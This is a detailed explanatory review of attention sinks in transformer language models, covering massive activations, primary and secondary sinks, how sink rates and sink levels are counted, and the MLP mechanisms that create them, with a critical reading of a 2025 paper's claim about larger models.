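# Attention sinks, model size and the reading of attention patterns

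## What are attention sinks, and what is a sink level?

An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionately high attention from later tokens although it carries little relevant meaning. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, such as words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Attention is how the model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and researchers often plot it to see which parts of a text mattered. In many models, the first token receives the largest share of attention, whatever that token is.

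*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats it as essential to the definition that a sink draws more attention than its meaning warrants. A token that draws heavy attention because it is important to the text is therefore not a sink. The usual example of a sink is the marker at the start of a language model's input, and in image models patches of plain background play the same role. The first sinks that researchers studied appear in a model's early layers and last through most of the rest. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes others that start around the middle of the network, sorts them into "sink levels", and reports that these levels become more regular in larger models.

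### How a decoder-only transformer works

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict each token from the tokens before it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of this design that the Llama models use and that later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow.

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, whose positions are numbered from 0. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, which is the token's first hidden state. Each layer in a stack revises the hidden states in turn, and a final step converts the last hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token.

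Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), which processes each token separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + block(normalised old hidden state)

Because the blocks only add, a large number that one block writes into a hidden state stays there until a later block cancels it. The normalisation step rescales each hidden state to a fixed length before it enters a block, so the block never receives a huge vector even when the hidden state itself has become huge. This design is called pre-norm.

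The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each normalised hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. The query of token i and the key of token j give a score, s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, where d is the number of dimensions in the head. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_i0) + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii)]

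The head's output for token i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum in the denominator stops at i because a causal mask hides all later tokens.

Softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, so a head cannot return a row of zeros even when no token is relevant. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so ten equally poor candidates get a weight of 0.1 each. If one of the ten scores 5 points above the rest, it gets about 94% of the weight (calculated from the formula). The mask also lets every token attend to the first one, which can attend only to itself.

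### The bright column in the attention map

An attention map plots the weights a_ij, with one row for each attending token and one column for each token that receives attention. A head that mostly attends to the previous token produces a bright diagonal. A sink produces a bright vertical column because many tokens attend strongly to the same token. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, running on ordinary web text, the first token is the most attended one in 76% of query-head pairs and receives 52% of all attention.

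Researchers observed this pattern before it was called an attention sink. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined BERT, an earlier transformer that has no causal mask and whose input contains a separator marker after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. An even spread over a 128-token segment would have given the two separators about 1/64 of the attention. The researchers doubted that the separators were collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because the separators attended almost entirely to separators. They suggested that a head attends to this marker as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing when its particular function does not apply. As evidence, they found that from about layer 5 on, changes in the attention to separators hardly altered BERT's output. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020),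 a review of the work on BERT, describes the same thing as a "vertical pattern" of attention to special markers and punctuation.

The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to reduce the memory a long-running chatbot uses to store the keys and values of all past tokens. When they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in Llama-2-13B, perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rose to 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. When they kept the book's first four tokens together with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, so the improvement depended little on the words at the start of the book.

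Xiao and colleagues explained the result by the two properties of attention described above. Softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere, and nearly every later token can attend to the earliest tokens, so those tokens are easy to train to receive the excess weight. In their attention maps of Llama-2-7B, the first two layers attend mainly to nearby tokens, while in later layers the initial token dominates across all heads. They also found that retaining one token was often not enough. Llama-2-7B needed about four before its perplexity levelled off, which they attributed to its training data not having a consistent first token.

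### Massive activations

Sink tokens usually also have unusual hidden states. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few of the individual numbers in hidden states, called activations, are enormous. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one hidden layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median 0.2, and at most four of some 40,000 qualified. The massive activations were in the same two coordinates for every input. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30, and from layer 3 on, most of the attention went to the tokens that carried them.

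This finding extended the idea of a sink beyond the start of the text. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have massive activations on the starting token alone. LLaMA2-7B has them on the first full stop or line break as well, and Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B also have them on other delimiters and on some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". The finding also shows a small weakness in the line-break test of Xiao and colleagues, because line breaks are already sinks in some models, though not in Llama-2-13B, the model they tested. In a much broader test, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed every item in the vocabulary, one at a time, at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models. In every model, more than 98% of the items developed massive activations there but rarely did so at later positions, so the effect on the first token depends almost entirely on its position.

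Massive activations can shrink while sinks persist, however. In the same paper, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models of 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied the normalisation. They measured the sink rate, which is the share of attention heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold. The ordinary pre-norm model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink rate of 46.0%. Adding a second normalisation at the exit of each block reduced the largest activation to 520 and left the sink rate at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink rate to 61.0%. The three models predicted text about equally well. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another case, in which massive activations shrank but sinks persisted after researchers weakened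 the training signal that passes through the values.

Even in a model that has both massive activations and a first-token sink, the two may start at different layers. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and one layer before it in Pythia, another family of open models, while in Llama both start at the same layer. An oversized hidden state is therefore good but indirect evidence of a sink in an ordinary pre-norm model, and it may appear a layer or two before the sink does.

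### Primary sinks, secondary sinks and sink levels

The extra sinks on full stops and line breaks had still looked like copies of the first-token sink, because they started in the same layer and lasted for as many layers. Wong and colleagues call all sinks of this kind primary. Secondary sinks appear in a later layer, usually in the middle of the network, and last for a variable number of layers. They draw less attention than the first-token sink but far more than an ordinary token.

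The main example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers that DeepSeek trained further on worked-out reasoning. The input consisted of long solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Tokens 0, 1 and 2 are primary sinks. Token 0 marks the beginning of the sequence, and the other two belong to the fixed template that wraps every conversation. Tokens 1120, 2768 and 9530 lie deep in the solution. Up to layer 22, their hidden states, keys and values all have about average length. The MLP of layer 22 changes this, and afterwards all three lengths track those of the first token. The hidden states become longer by orders of magnitude, while the keys and values become shorter than average.

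Primary and secondary sinks are distinguished by their depth in the network, not their position in the text. In the paper's example, LLaMA2-7B-Chat has a sink on the eleventh token, which counts as primary because it appears and disappears at the same layers as the first-token sink. The paper reports no secondary sinks in that model. Nearly all the models where it does report them descend from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

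A secondary sink has a creation layer, written l_start, at which the token becomes a sink, and a lifetime, which is the number of layers for which it remains one. A sink level is a pair of these values, so sinks that share both belong to the same level. In the DeepSeek model, Wong and colleagues found 75 secondary sinks in 30 solutions, all with creation layer 22 but with lifetimes ranging from 2 to 22 layers. Sinks at (22, 2) and (22, 22) are therefore on different levels, even though both start at layer 22.

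The word "sink" fits these tokens slightly less well than it fits the first token. Wong and colleagues describe secondary sinks as falling on semantically uninformative tokens, and many are spaces, commas or line breaks. But in the DeepSeek model, 18% of them are the digit "1" and another 5% are "2". A digit in the solution to a math problem may well carry information, and Wong and colleagues do not test whether these digits did.

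The pair of numbers also works only if a sink starts once, at a definite layer, and ends once. Later measurements suggest that this is true of some models but not others. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that the layer at which sinks form varies from prompt to prompt in several models, including Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-Z1-32B. In Qwen3.6-27B, sink-like states can appear, disappear and reappear. A token whose sink-like state reappears has no single lifetime, so its level would depend on which appearance one counted.

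### The claim about larger models

Wong and colleagues write in their abstract that sink levels in larger models appear "in a more deterministic and frequent manner", and give the examples of three levels in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B. They define neither adjective. "Deterministic" seems to refer to their finding, in the body of the paper, that as scale increases, the number of distinct levels decreases in most models, and creation layers and lifetimes concentrate on a few characteristic values. Readers can check this by counting. The word cannot have its usual meaning in computing, because a trained network of any size computes the same hidden states from the same text, apart from rounding. "Frequent" is less clear. It could mean that larger models have more secondary sinks in total, or that each remaining level contains more of them, and either could be true without the other.

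The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in December 2025. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, lists it in its 2026 programme as a paper at the workshop on Unifying Concept Representation Learning (UCRL). Workshops have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference. Wong and colleagues kept the sentence about larger models unchanged in the abstract listed there. The workshop took place alongside ICLR in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. Submissions could be up to six pages long and were reviewed double-blind, according to the workshop's *Call for Papers*. The workshop is non-archival, so authors can still publish their work elsewhere. Reviewers did not have to consider appendices, and this paper's appendix contains the tables of creation layers and sink counts for each model, which are needed to check the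 claim about size.

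## How are sinks counted, and how much does the count depend on the rule?

A sink count can be a number of heads, tokens or sink levels, and researchers must choose a cutoff for each. The claim about larger models concerns sink levels, whereas studies of the first-token sink usually report a share of heads. Either measure can change without the other changing.

### Sink-scores and sink rates

Both attention-based measures start from the average attention that a token receives. Number the tokens of a text from 0 to T − 1, and let a_tk be the attention weight that token t gives to token k in one head. Wong and colleagues define the sink-score of token k in that head as

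sink-score_k = [a_kk + a_(k+1)k + … + a_(T−1)k] / (T − k)

The sum starts at token k because earlier tokens cannot attend to it. Averaging over all heads in a layer gives the token's sink-score for the layer.

Suppose a model with one layer and two heads processes a text of four tokens. In head A, the four tokens give the first token weights of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the head's sink-score is 0.85. In head B, the weights are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the sink-score is 0.40. The score for the layer is 0.625.

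The sink rate turns these averages into a yes or no for each head. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed it in this form:

sink rate = (heads in which the first token's sink-score exceeds ε) / (all heads in the model)

In the example, the sink rate is 100% at a threshold ε of 0.3, since both heads exceed it, and 50% at a threshold of 0.8. The rate does not depend on how far a head's score is above or below the threshold. If both heads had a sink-score of 0.625, the layer's score would not change, but the sink rate at 0.8 would fall to zero.

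The leading 1 in each list of weights carries no information, because the first token can attend only to itself. Without it, the averages would be 0.80 and 0.20, and the sink rate would drop to 50% at the lower threshold and to zero at the higher one, which 0.80 does not exceed. In practice this matters little for the first token, since in a text of 64 tokens the compulsory 1 raises the average by at most 0.016 (calculated). Counting a token's attention to itself matters more near the end of a text. The last token's sink-score is only its attention to itself, so the score can be high even though no other token attends to it.

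### Choosing a threshold

Gu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict and because the results depended less on text length than at higher values. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, also use 0.3 by default but switch to 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models. At 0.3, Gu and colleagues report a sink rate of 99% for LLaMA3-8B. At 0.8, Barbero and colleagues report 46% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models and prompts also differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but the two figures can't be compared to measure how sinks changed between the two versions.

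A share of heads is also easily mistaken for a share of attention. Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token in Llama 3.1 405B, and they refer readers to the section that reports the model's sink rate of 78.29%. That rate does not establish the claim, because if 78.29% of heads give the first token an average weight above 0.8, the token's share of all attention could be anywhere from about 63% to about 96% (calculated from the definition).

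The result of a single experiment often holds up better under a change of threshold than a comparison between papers does. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) forced a token to attend only to itself and measured the sink rate at that token's position instead of the first. The overall trends were the same at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. This suggests that the direction of the effect does not depend on the threshold within that range, which does not include 0.8.

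Some theoretical work needs a much stricter definition. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) defines a position as an ε-sink if every position gives it a weight of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. A smaller ε makes this test stricter, the opposite of its effect in the sink rate. Head A in the example would pass only if ε were at least 0.3, and head B only if it were at least 0.8. The definition suits proofs about what a head outputs when nearly all its attention goes to one token. But taken literally, it rules out secondary sinks in any model with a causal mask, because the tokens before a secondary sink give it a weight of zero.

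### Text length and hidden tokens

Gu and colleagues found that, at a fixed threshold, the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, and that it falls more at stricter thresholds. They therefore recommend fixing the text length, and they use 64 tokens. Barbero and colleagues used texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens in one set of experiments.

Part of the difficulty is that a threshold of 0.3 is stricter, relative to evenly spread attention, in longer texts. If every token spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it could attend to, the first token would receive an average weight of 0.074 in a text of 64 tokens, but only 0.007 in a text of 1,024 (calculated). The threshold is therefore about 4 times the even-spread level in the short text and about 41 times in the long one. *Before Attention Sinks Form* accounts for this by also dividing the measured attention by the even-spread level for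 each prompt.

The design of the model can lower the sink rate as well. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, some layers use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. Once the first token has left the window, its weight must be zero. If the denominator includes heads from these layers, the sink rate does not distinguish heads that cannot attend to the first token from those that can but do not. *Before Attention Sinks Form* therefore measures GPT-OSS only at the layers with full attention.

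### The cosine rule

The sink rate concerns one chosen position, normally the first, so a secondary sink on token 1,120 does not add to it. To find secondary sinks, researchers have to examine every token at every layer. Wong and colleagues began by looking for high attention weights in solutions written by three models. The sinks they found had hidden states at least ten times as long as those of ordinary tokens and pointing in nearly the same direction as that of the first token. They then used the direction alone as a faster test. Token t counts as a sink at layer l if

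cos(h_t, h_0) = (h_t · h_0) / (|h_t| |h_0|) > 0.95

where h_t and h_0 are the hidden states of token t and of the first token at that layer. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A value of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees.

This test is hard for two ordinary hidden states with thousands of coordinates to pass, but massive activations make it easy. If two hidden states have the same massive activations in the same proportions and are unrelated in all other coordinates, their cosine exceeds 0.95 whenever the massive coordinates account for more than 95% of each vector's squared length (calculated). So the rule mostly tests whether a token has acquired the first token's massive activations.

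The cosine rule does not measure attention, and its results can be the opposite of those from a rule that does. There is good reason to expect the tokens it selects to attract attention, because normalisation removes differences in length, so two hidden states with the same direction produce the same key before the model adds information about position. But when Gu and colleagues fed Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B texts in which one token was repeated throughout, the sink rate was 0% in all three models. They proved that all the hidden states in such a text are identical, so every token carries the massive activations and the attention spreads out among them. The cosine rule would classify every token after the first in these texts as a sink, because every cosine would be 1.

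The cosine rule could also make the opposite error and miss a token that draws heavy attention but whose hidden state points in some other direction. This is a practical concern because Sun and colleagues trained models whose first-token sinks persisted after the massive activations had shrunk. Wong and colleagues detected no secondary sinks in the Llama, Mathstral and CodeLlama models, which means that no later token came to resemble the first one closely enough. Those models may still have mid-network sinks of another kind. The paper does not report how many of the sinks found by attention the cosine rule recovers, or how much attention each token flagged by the rule receives across the 11 model families. Either figure would show how far to trust the rule outside the models on which the researchers developed it.

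The rule also cannot identify the layer at which the first token becomes a sink, because the cosine of a vector with itself is always 1. Yet the paper's tables give a starting layer for primary sinks in every model, including many in which the first token is the only primary sink. Wong and colleagues must have used a further criterion in these cases that the paper does not describe.

Their starting layers, 3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 6 for Qwen3-8B, do fit a hidden-state criterion. *Before Attention Sinks Form* dated the first-token sink by attention in the same two models and found a median of layer 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 for Qwen3-8B. If both papers number layers the same way, this one-layer lag is expected from the architecture. The MLP changes the hidden state after the attention block in the same layer has run, so attention can respond only in the next layer. But the lag is not constant.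 In 10 of 50 short prompts, the attention sink in Qwen3-8B formed at layer 3, although the massive activation did not appear before layer 6 in any of the 50.

### From detected tokens to sink levels

The cosine rule labels each token at each layer. These labels give each token's creation layer and its lifetime in layers. The last step is to count the distinct pairs of creation layer and lifetime across all tokens.

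Small choices in measuring the lifetime can change the total. Imagine a model in which four tokens pass the test at the following layers:

- Token P: layers 5, 6, 7 and 8
- Token Q: layers 5, 6, 7 and 8
- Token R: layers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9
- Token S: layers 5, 6, 8 and 9

P and Q are both at level (5, 4). R is at level (5, 5), although it differs from them at only one layer, where its cosine might be 0.951 and theirs 0.949. The level of S depends on how one treats the gap at layer 7.

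| Treatment of the gap | Level of token S | Distinct levels among the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End the lifetime at the first gap | (5, 2) | 3 |
| Count only the layers that pass | (5, 4) | 2 |
| Count every layer from first to last | (5, 5) | 2 |
| Treat each run as a new sink | (5, 2) and (8, 2) | 4 |

If we also merged levels whose lifetimes differ by one layer, the second and third treatments would leave only one level. So the same four tokens can give any total from one to four.

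Wong and colleagues do not state in the paper how they treat gaps, whether they merge neighbouring lifetimes, or whether the creation layer counts towards the lifetime. Anyone repeating the count would need to take the rule from their public code or choose one.

We don't know how often secondary sinks have gaps, but gaps are common in the first-token sinks of some models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* counts a first-token sink as formed at the earliest layer where at least half the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3, ignoring attention from the first 16 tokens. In Qwen3.6-27B, where only 16 of the 64 layers have full attention, 27 of 50 prompts of 256 tokens met this condition at some layer. The sink still met it at the next full-attention layer in only 5 of those 27. The researchers also tried requiring the condition to hold for two or three consecutive layers, which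 excludes brief crossings but changes the layer at which some sinks are counted as starting.

They then tested 24 combinations of their rule's three settings. The median starting layer stayed at 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and at 7 in Qwen3-8B, but ranged from 6 to 11 in GLM-Z1-32B. They also labelled the spread of starting layers for each combination. Qwen3-8B was "deterministic" in 14 combinations and "clustered" in the other 10, while GLM-Z1-32B was "dispersed" in 15, "deterministic" in 5 and "clustered" in 4. These results concern the first-token sink, but they are a reason for caution when Wong and colleagues call sink levels in larger models "deterministic", because changing the rule can change whether the same model gets that label.

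Longer texts can have the same effect. The researchers cut the same 30 texts to 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens and ran them through Qwen3-8B. At 64 tokens, the sink formed at layer 7 in 28 texts and at layer 3 in two. At both longer lengths, it formed at layer 7 in all 30.

### The line between primary and secondary sinks

Counting secondary sinks requires first excluding the primary ones, and some entries in the published tables make that distinction unclear. A secondary sink should start later than the primary ones, but in Qwen2-Math-1.5B, Wong and colleagues report that the primary sinks and 88% of the secondary sinks both start at layer 3. Something else must distinguish them there, presumably their lifetime. The tables also list exactly one secondary sink per solution for Microsoft's Phi-4, always starting at layer 4, but the paper omits Phi-4 from its list of model families with secondary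 sinks.

The number of primary sinks is not stable either. The totals in the tables imply that the DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters has two per solution in a set of 30 solutions and three in a set of 500. By the same calculation, the 32-billion-parameter version has three in the smaller set and two in the larger. The paper does not explain these differences, which may come from how the researchers formatted the prompts or from an error in the totals. They do not directly affect the secondary counts, but they show that even sinks at the very start of the text can change category between runs.

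### Rare levels and sample size

Counting distinct pairs gives a level with one sink as much weight as a level with a thousand. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all 75 secondary sinks in the smaller set started at layer 22, but one of the 214 in the larger set started at layer 23 (calculated from the published percentages). That one sink raises the number of creation layers from one to two and adds at least one level. If a creation layer accounts for 1 in 214 sinks, a random sample of 75 would miss it about 70% of the time, so its absence from the smaller set could easily be chance.

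The larger set, however, contained 0.4 secondary sinks per solution, compared with 2.5 in the smaller one, so the count depends on the choice of problems as well as on the number of solutions.

Models also differ in how many sinks they contribute. From the same 30 solutions, Wong and colleagues counted 7 secondary sinks in Qwen2-7B and 95,854 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2-7B can therefore show at most seven levels, however irregular its sinks are, while rare levels are much more likely to appear in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A fair comparison would sample the same number of sinks from each model, or report only levels above a minimum share. The three levels that the abstract gives for QwQ-32B appear incomplete, since the 116 sinks in the larger set started at at least four different layers (calculated).

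Another remedy is to weight each creation layer by its share of the sinks. If p_1, p_2 and so on are these shares, then

effective number of creation layers = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + …)

The result is 1 if all sinks start at one layer and 2 if they are split evenly between two. For the DeepSeek model in the larger set, the result is 1.01, while the plain count is 2. The same formula would work for full sink levels, but the tables do not give lifetimes, and they list only the three most common creation layers for each model.

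### Layers in models of different depth

Larger models usually have more layers, which complicates comparisons by size. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and the 405B version has 126. If a sink can start at any layer and last for any number of the remaining layers, the smaller model has 528 possible levels and the larger has 8,001 (calculated). Counting in absolute layers therefore allows more distinct levels in a deeper model.

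Relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the network, makes positions comparable across models, but grouping these fractions into bands introduces a bias in the other direction. A band covering a tenth of the network contains about 3 layers in the smaller Llama model and 12 or 13 in the larger one. Sinks that start five layers apart would always fall into different bands in the smaller model but often into the same band in the larger one. The larger model would then seem to have fewer levels even if its sinks were just as many layers apart. Wong and colleagues report absolute layers, so this grouping did not produce the decrease they describe.

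## How does a token become a sink partway through the network?

The first-token sink is easier to explain than a secondary sink, because the causal mask treats position 0 differently from every other position. A token deep in a text can attend to thousands of earlier tokens, and so can its neighbours, so the mask does not set it apart. In both cases, though, an MLP writes a vector with an unusually large norm into the token's hidden state, and research on first tokens explains how an MLP can do this.

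### Why position 0 is different

The first token can attend only to itself, so each head returns that token's own value vector. For a later token, a head returns a weighted average of several value vectors, whose differences partly cancel out. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the first-token sink to this difference. They describe a circuit in the first two layers in which the attention block gives position 0 an output with an unusually stable direction, and the MLPs amplify it into a long vector that points the same way in nearly every text.

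They estimate the size of the difference with a simplified model. All value vectors have length 1 and share a common component of length α, while the rest of each vector points in a random direction. If a token gives weights p_0, p_1 and so on to the tokens it can attend to, the expected squared length of its attention output is

α² + (1 − α²)(p_0² + p_1² + …)

The token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so its single attention weight is 1 and its output has length 1. With α = 0.6, the calculated output length is 0.65 for a token that spreads its attention evenly over 10 tokens and 0.61 for one that spreads it over 100. Measured lengths in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B also fall, from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.73 at position 4 and 0.59 at position 64.

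Peng and colleagues suggest that the MLPs respond to this difference in length, but length alone is unlikely to explain why a token develops massive activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, the attention output has nearly the same length at position 0 (1.04) and position 1 (1.03), yet normally only the token at position 0 develops them.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned the token at position 10 in Llama-2-7B into a sink in two ways. First, they blocked it from attending to any earlier token, so that its attention output, like the first token's, was only its own value vector. Separately, they left the mask unchanged and pushed the token's attention output further from the average, in the direction in which it already differed. No sink appeared when they instead multiplied the whole output by the same factor, so the output's deviation from the average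 matters more than its length.

In these experiments, changing one token in a working model turned it into a sink, which is good evidence that the lack of averaging causes the first-token sink. The mask experiment had the same result in Llama-3-8B. It also shows that a token in the middle of a text can become a sink, but doesn't explain why an unmodified token would become one only at layer 22.

Because this circuit depends on position, it should work without a special marker at the start of the text. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, the circuit still worked in the Llama models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sink rate over all layers fell from 90% to 79%, but almost all of the drop was in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the rate was 92% with the marker and 91% without it. In Mistral-7B, however, removing the marker reduced the sink rate from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues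 attribute this to training with a sliding window, but they did not test the explanation by training models with and without one.

GPT-2 produces the same result through a different mechanism. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and its queries include a learned constant called the query bias. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the first layer's MLP turns the vector for the first position into one with massive activations. The key made from that vector aligns with the query bias, so later tokens give the first token a high attention score regardless of their own content.

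In 300 texts of 40 tokens each, tokens in the second half gave the first token an average of 56% of their attention in the middle and later layers. Removing the query bias reduced this average to 25%, and replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced it to 2%. Erasing the first token's own embedding left the average at 56%. As Ran-Milo and colleagues point out, models that lack any one of these components still have first-token sinks, so this circuit cannot explain all of them.

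### How an MLP produces a massive activation

In Llama and Qwen models, an MLP consists of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron j has three learned vectors: a gate vector g_j, an "up" vector u_j and an output vector d_j. For a normalised hidden state h, the MLP computes

MLP(h) = sum over all j of SiLU(g_j · h) × (u_j · h) × d_j

The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. A neuron therefore contributes little when its gate vector points away from the input.

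Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single channel (one coordinate of h) can trigger massive activations. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens without a start marker. In one sequence, the first token was the Czech word "stejně". When it reached the MLP of the second layer, it had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and magnitudes below 2 in all other channels. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. Only the first token came out of the MLP with massive activations.

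They also proved a theorem about how an MLP responds to one large input. Let x be the value in channel i, and keep all other channels fixed. As x grows, g_j · h and u_j · h both grow in proportion to x, so their product grows with x². The gate removes every neuron whose gate vector has a negative value in that channel. For very large x,

MLP(h) = x² y* + terms that grow more slowly than x²

y* = sum of g_ji × u_ji × d_j over the neurons with g_ji > 0

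Here g_ji and u_ji are the values of the two vectors in channel i. The vector y* depends only on the model's weights, so the output approaches the same direction whatever the text. If x is large and negative, as it is in some models, the same argument applies to the neurons with g_ji < 0.

A quadratic response alone does not produce massive activations, because the sum over thousands of neurons could spread the output across all coordinates. This does not happen in LLaMA-3.2-1B because neuron 1,417 accounts for 99.98% of the total squared weight in the sum for channel 894, and that neuron's output vector has a few very large coordinates. None of the model's other 2,047 channels depends so heavily on one neuron.

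The theorem describes the limit of very large x, and 8.8 may not be large enough. Mao and colleagues therefore gave the MLP random input vectors and moved the largest value in each into a chosen channel. Massive activations appeared when they chose channel 894 but not channel 0 or 1,742. So a large value in channel 894 is enough to produce massive activations, even when the rest of the input is random.

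A second experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. In ten ordinary sentences, they overwrote the first token's value in channel 894 and measured its sink-score in the next layer. The score stayed near its normal 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards and fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below, so the channel can switch the sink off. But the other tokens in the random sequence had values between about −1 and 1, and setting the first token's value within that range left its sink intact. The sink therefore doesn't need a high value in channel 894, and the token's other channels must be enough to maintain it.

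Mao and colleagues found a gating channel in all six models they examined, always in one of the first five layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, one of the two dominant neurons is neuron 7,890, which Li and colleagues had also singled out because of its unusually long weight vectors. In an older account, Sun and colleagues (2026) also describe a quadratic response, but they treat the gate as nearly linear. Mao and colleagues found this to be roughly true in only one of the six models.

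Other parts of the network can partly compensate for losing this MLP. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, removed it from layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the first token's massive activations normally appear. The first token still developed large activations in the middle layers, but they faded in deeper ones. When they removed only the normalisation step before the MLP, the massive activations lasted but were much smaller.

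Once a token has massive activations, the next layer's normalisation makes its other coordinates negligible. In layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the largest coordinate of the first token's normalised state was 263 times the average. As a result, the token's key is almost the same in every text. In many heads, nearly all queries have a positive score with that key, so the token becomes a sink. Any later token that acquires the same massive activations should attract the same queries.

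### The MLP in layer 22

Tokens apparently become secondary sinks when an MLP aligns their vectors with the first token's. Wong and colleagues followed the 75 tokens that become secondary sinks at layer 22 of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They measured the cosine similarity between these tokens and the first token at each step inside that layer's MLP. It rose from fairly low at the input to close to 1 at the output.

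This measurement is stronger evidence of where the sink comes from than an ordinary correlation would be, because each block only adds its output to the hidden state. If the hidden state suddenly becomes much longer, some block must have added a long vector, and at layer 22 that vector is the MLP's output. The measurement does not explain why the MLP responds to some line breaks and digits but not others.

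Wong and colleagues collected the MLP's inputs for 250 sink tokens and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. They then fed each of these directions into the MLP separately, with a positive or negative sign and scaled to match real inputs. The output aligned with the first token's direction for some components and signs but not others. Several components produced an aligned output, even though principal components are at right angles to one another.

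Secondary sinks may therefore reach the same state from quite different starting points. But no real text produces a pure principal component as an input. The experiment shows what the MLP can do with such a direction, but doesn't establish which part of a real token's hidden state triggers this effect.

The result is compatible with a single gating channel, because several vectors at right angles to one another can all have a substantial value in the same channel. Mao and colleagues looked for gating channels by comparing the first token with the second, so their method would miss a channel that acts only on later tokens. QwQ-32B is the only model in Mao and colleagues' study in which Wong and colleagues also found secondary sinks. Its gating channel for the first token is in the fifth layer, but 97% of its secondary sinks in the set of 30 solutions start at layer 38. Analysing the MLP of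 layer 38 in the same way would show whether it too has a gating channel.

### How early the outcome is settled

Wong and colleagues argue that the model has largely determined which tokens will become sinks before layer 22. As their first evidence, they compared the hidden states, attention outputs and MLP outputs of future sinks with those of ordinary tokens that carry little meaning. They plotted these vectors with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The two groups overlapped in the early layers but formed clear, separate clusters by layer 19.

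The map shows that the two groups differ by layer 19, but the layer-22 MLP may not respond to that difference. The map also gives no error rate for predicting which tokens become sinks. Training a classifier on layer-19 hidden states and testing it on new texts would provide one.

In the second experiment, Wong and colleagues replaced a future sink's hidden state, attention output or MLP output at a chosen layer with the average over non-sink tokens. They then ran the remaining layers and checked whether the sink still appeared. Replacements in early layers often prevented it, and replacements in later layers did so more often. This shows that the token's activations before layer 22 help cause the sink.

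The increase with depth suggests a gradual process. After an early swap, the remaining layers can still draw on earlier tokens to rebuild what the token has lost. A later swap leaves fewer layers to do this. If the early layers alone determined the outcome, a swap shortly after them would work nearly as well as one just before layer 22.

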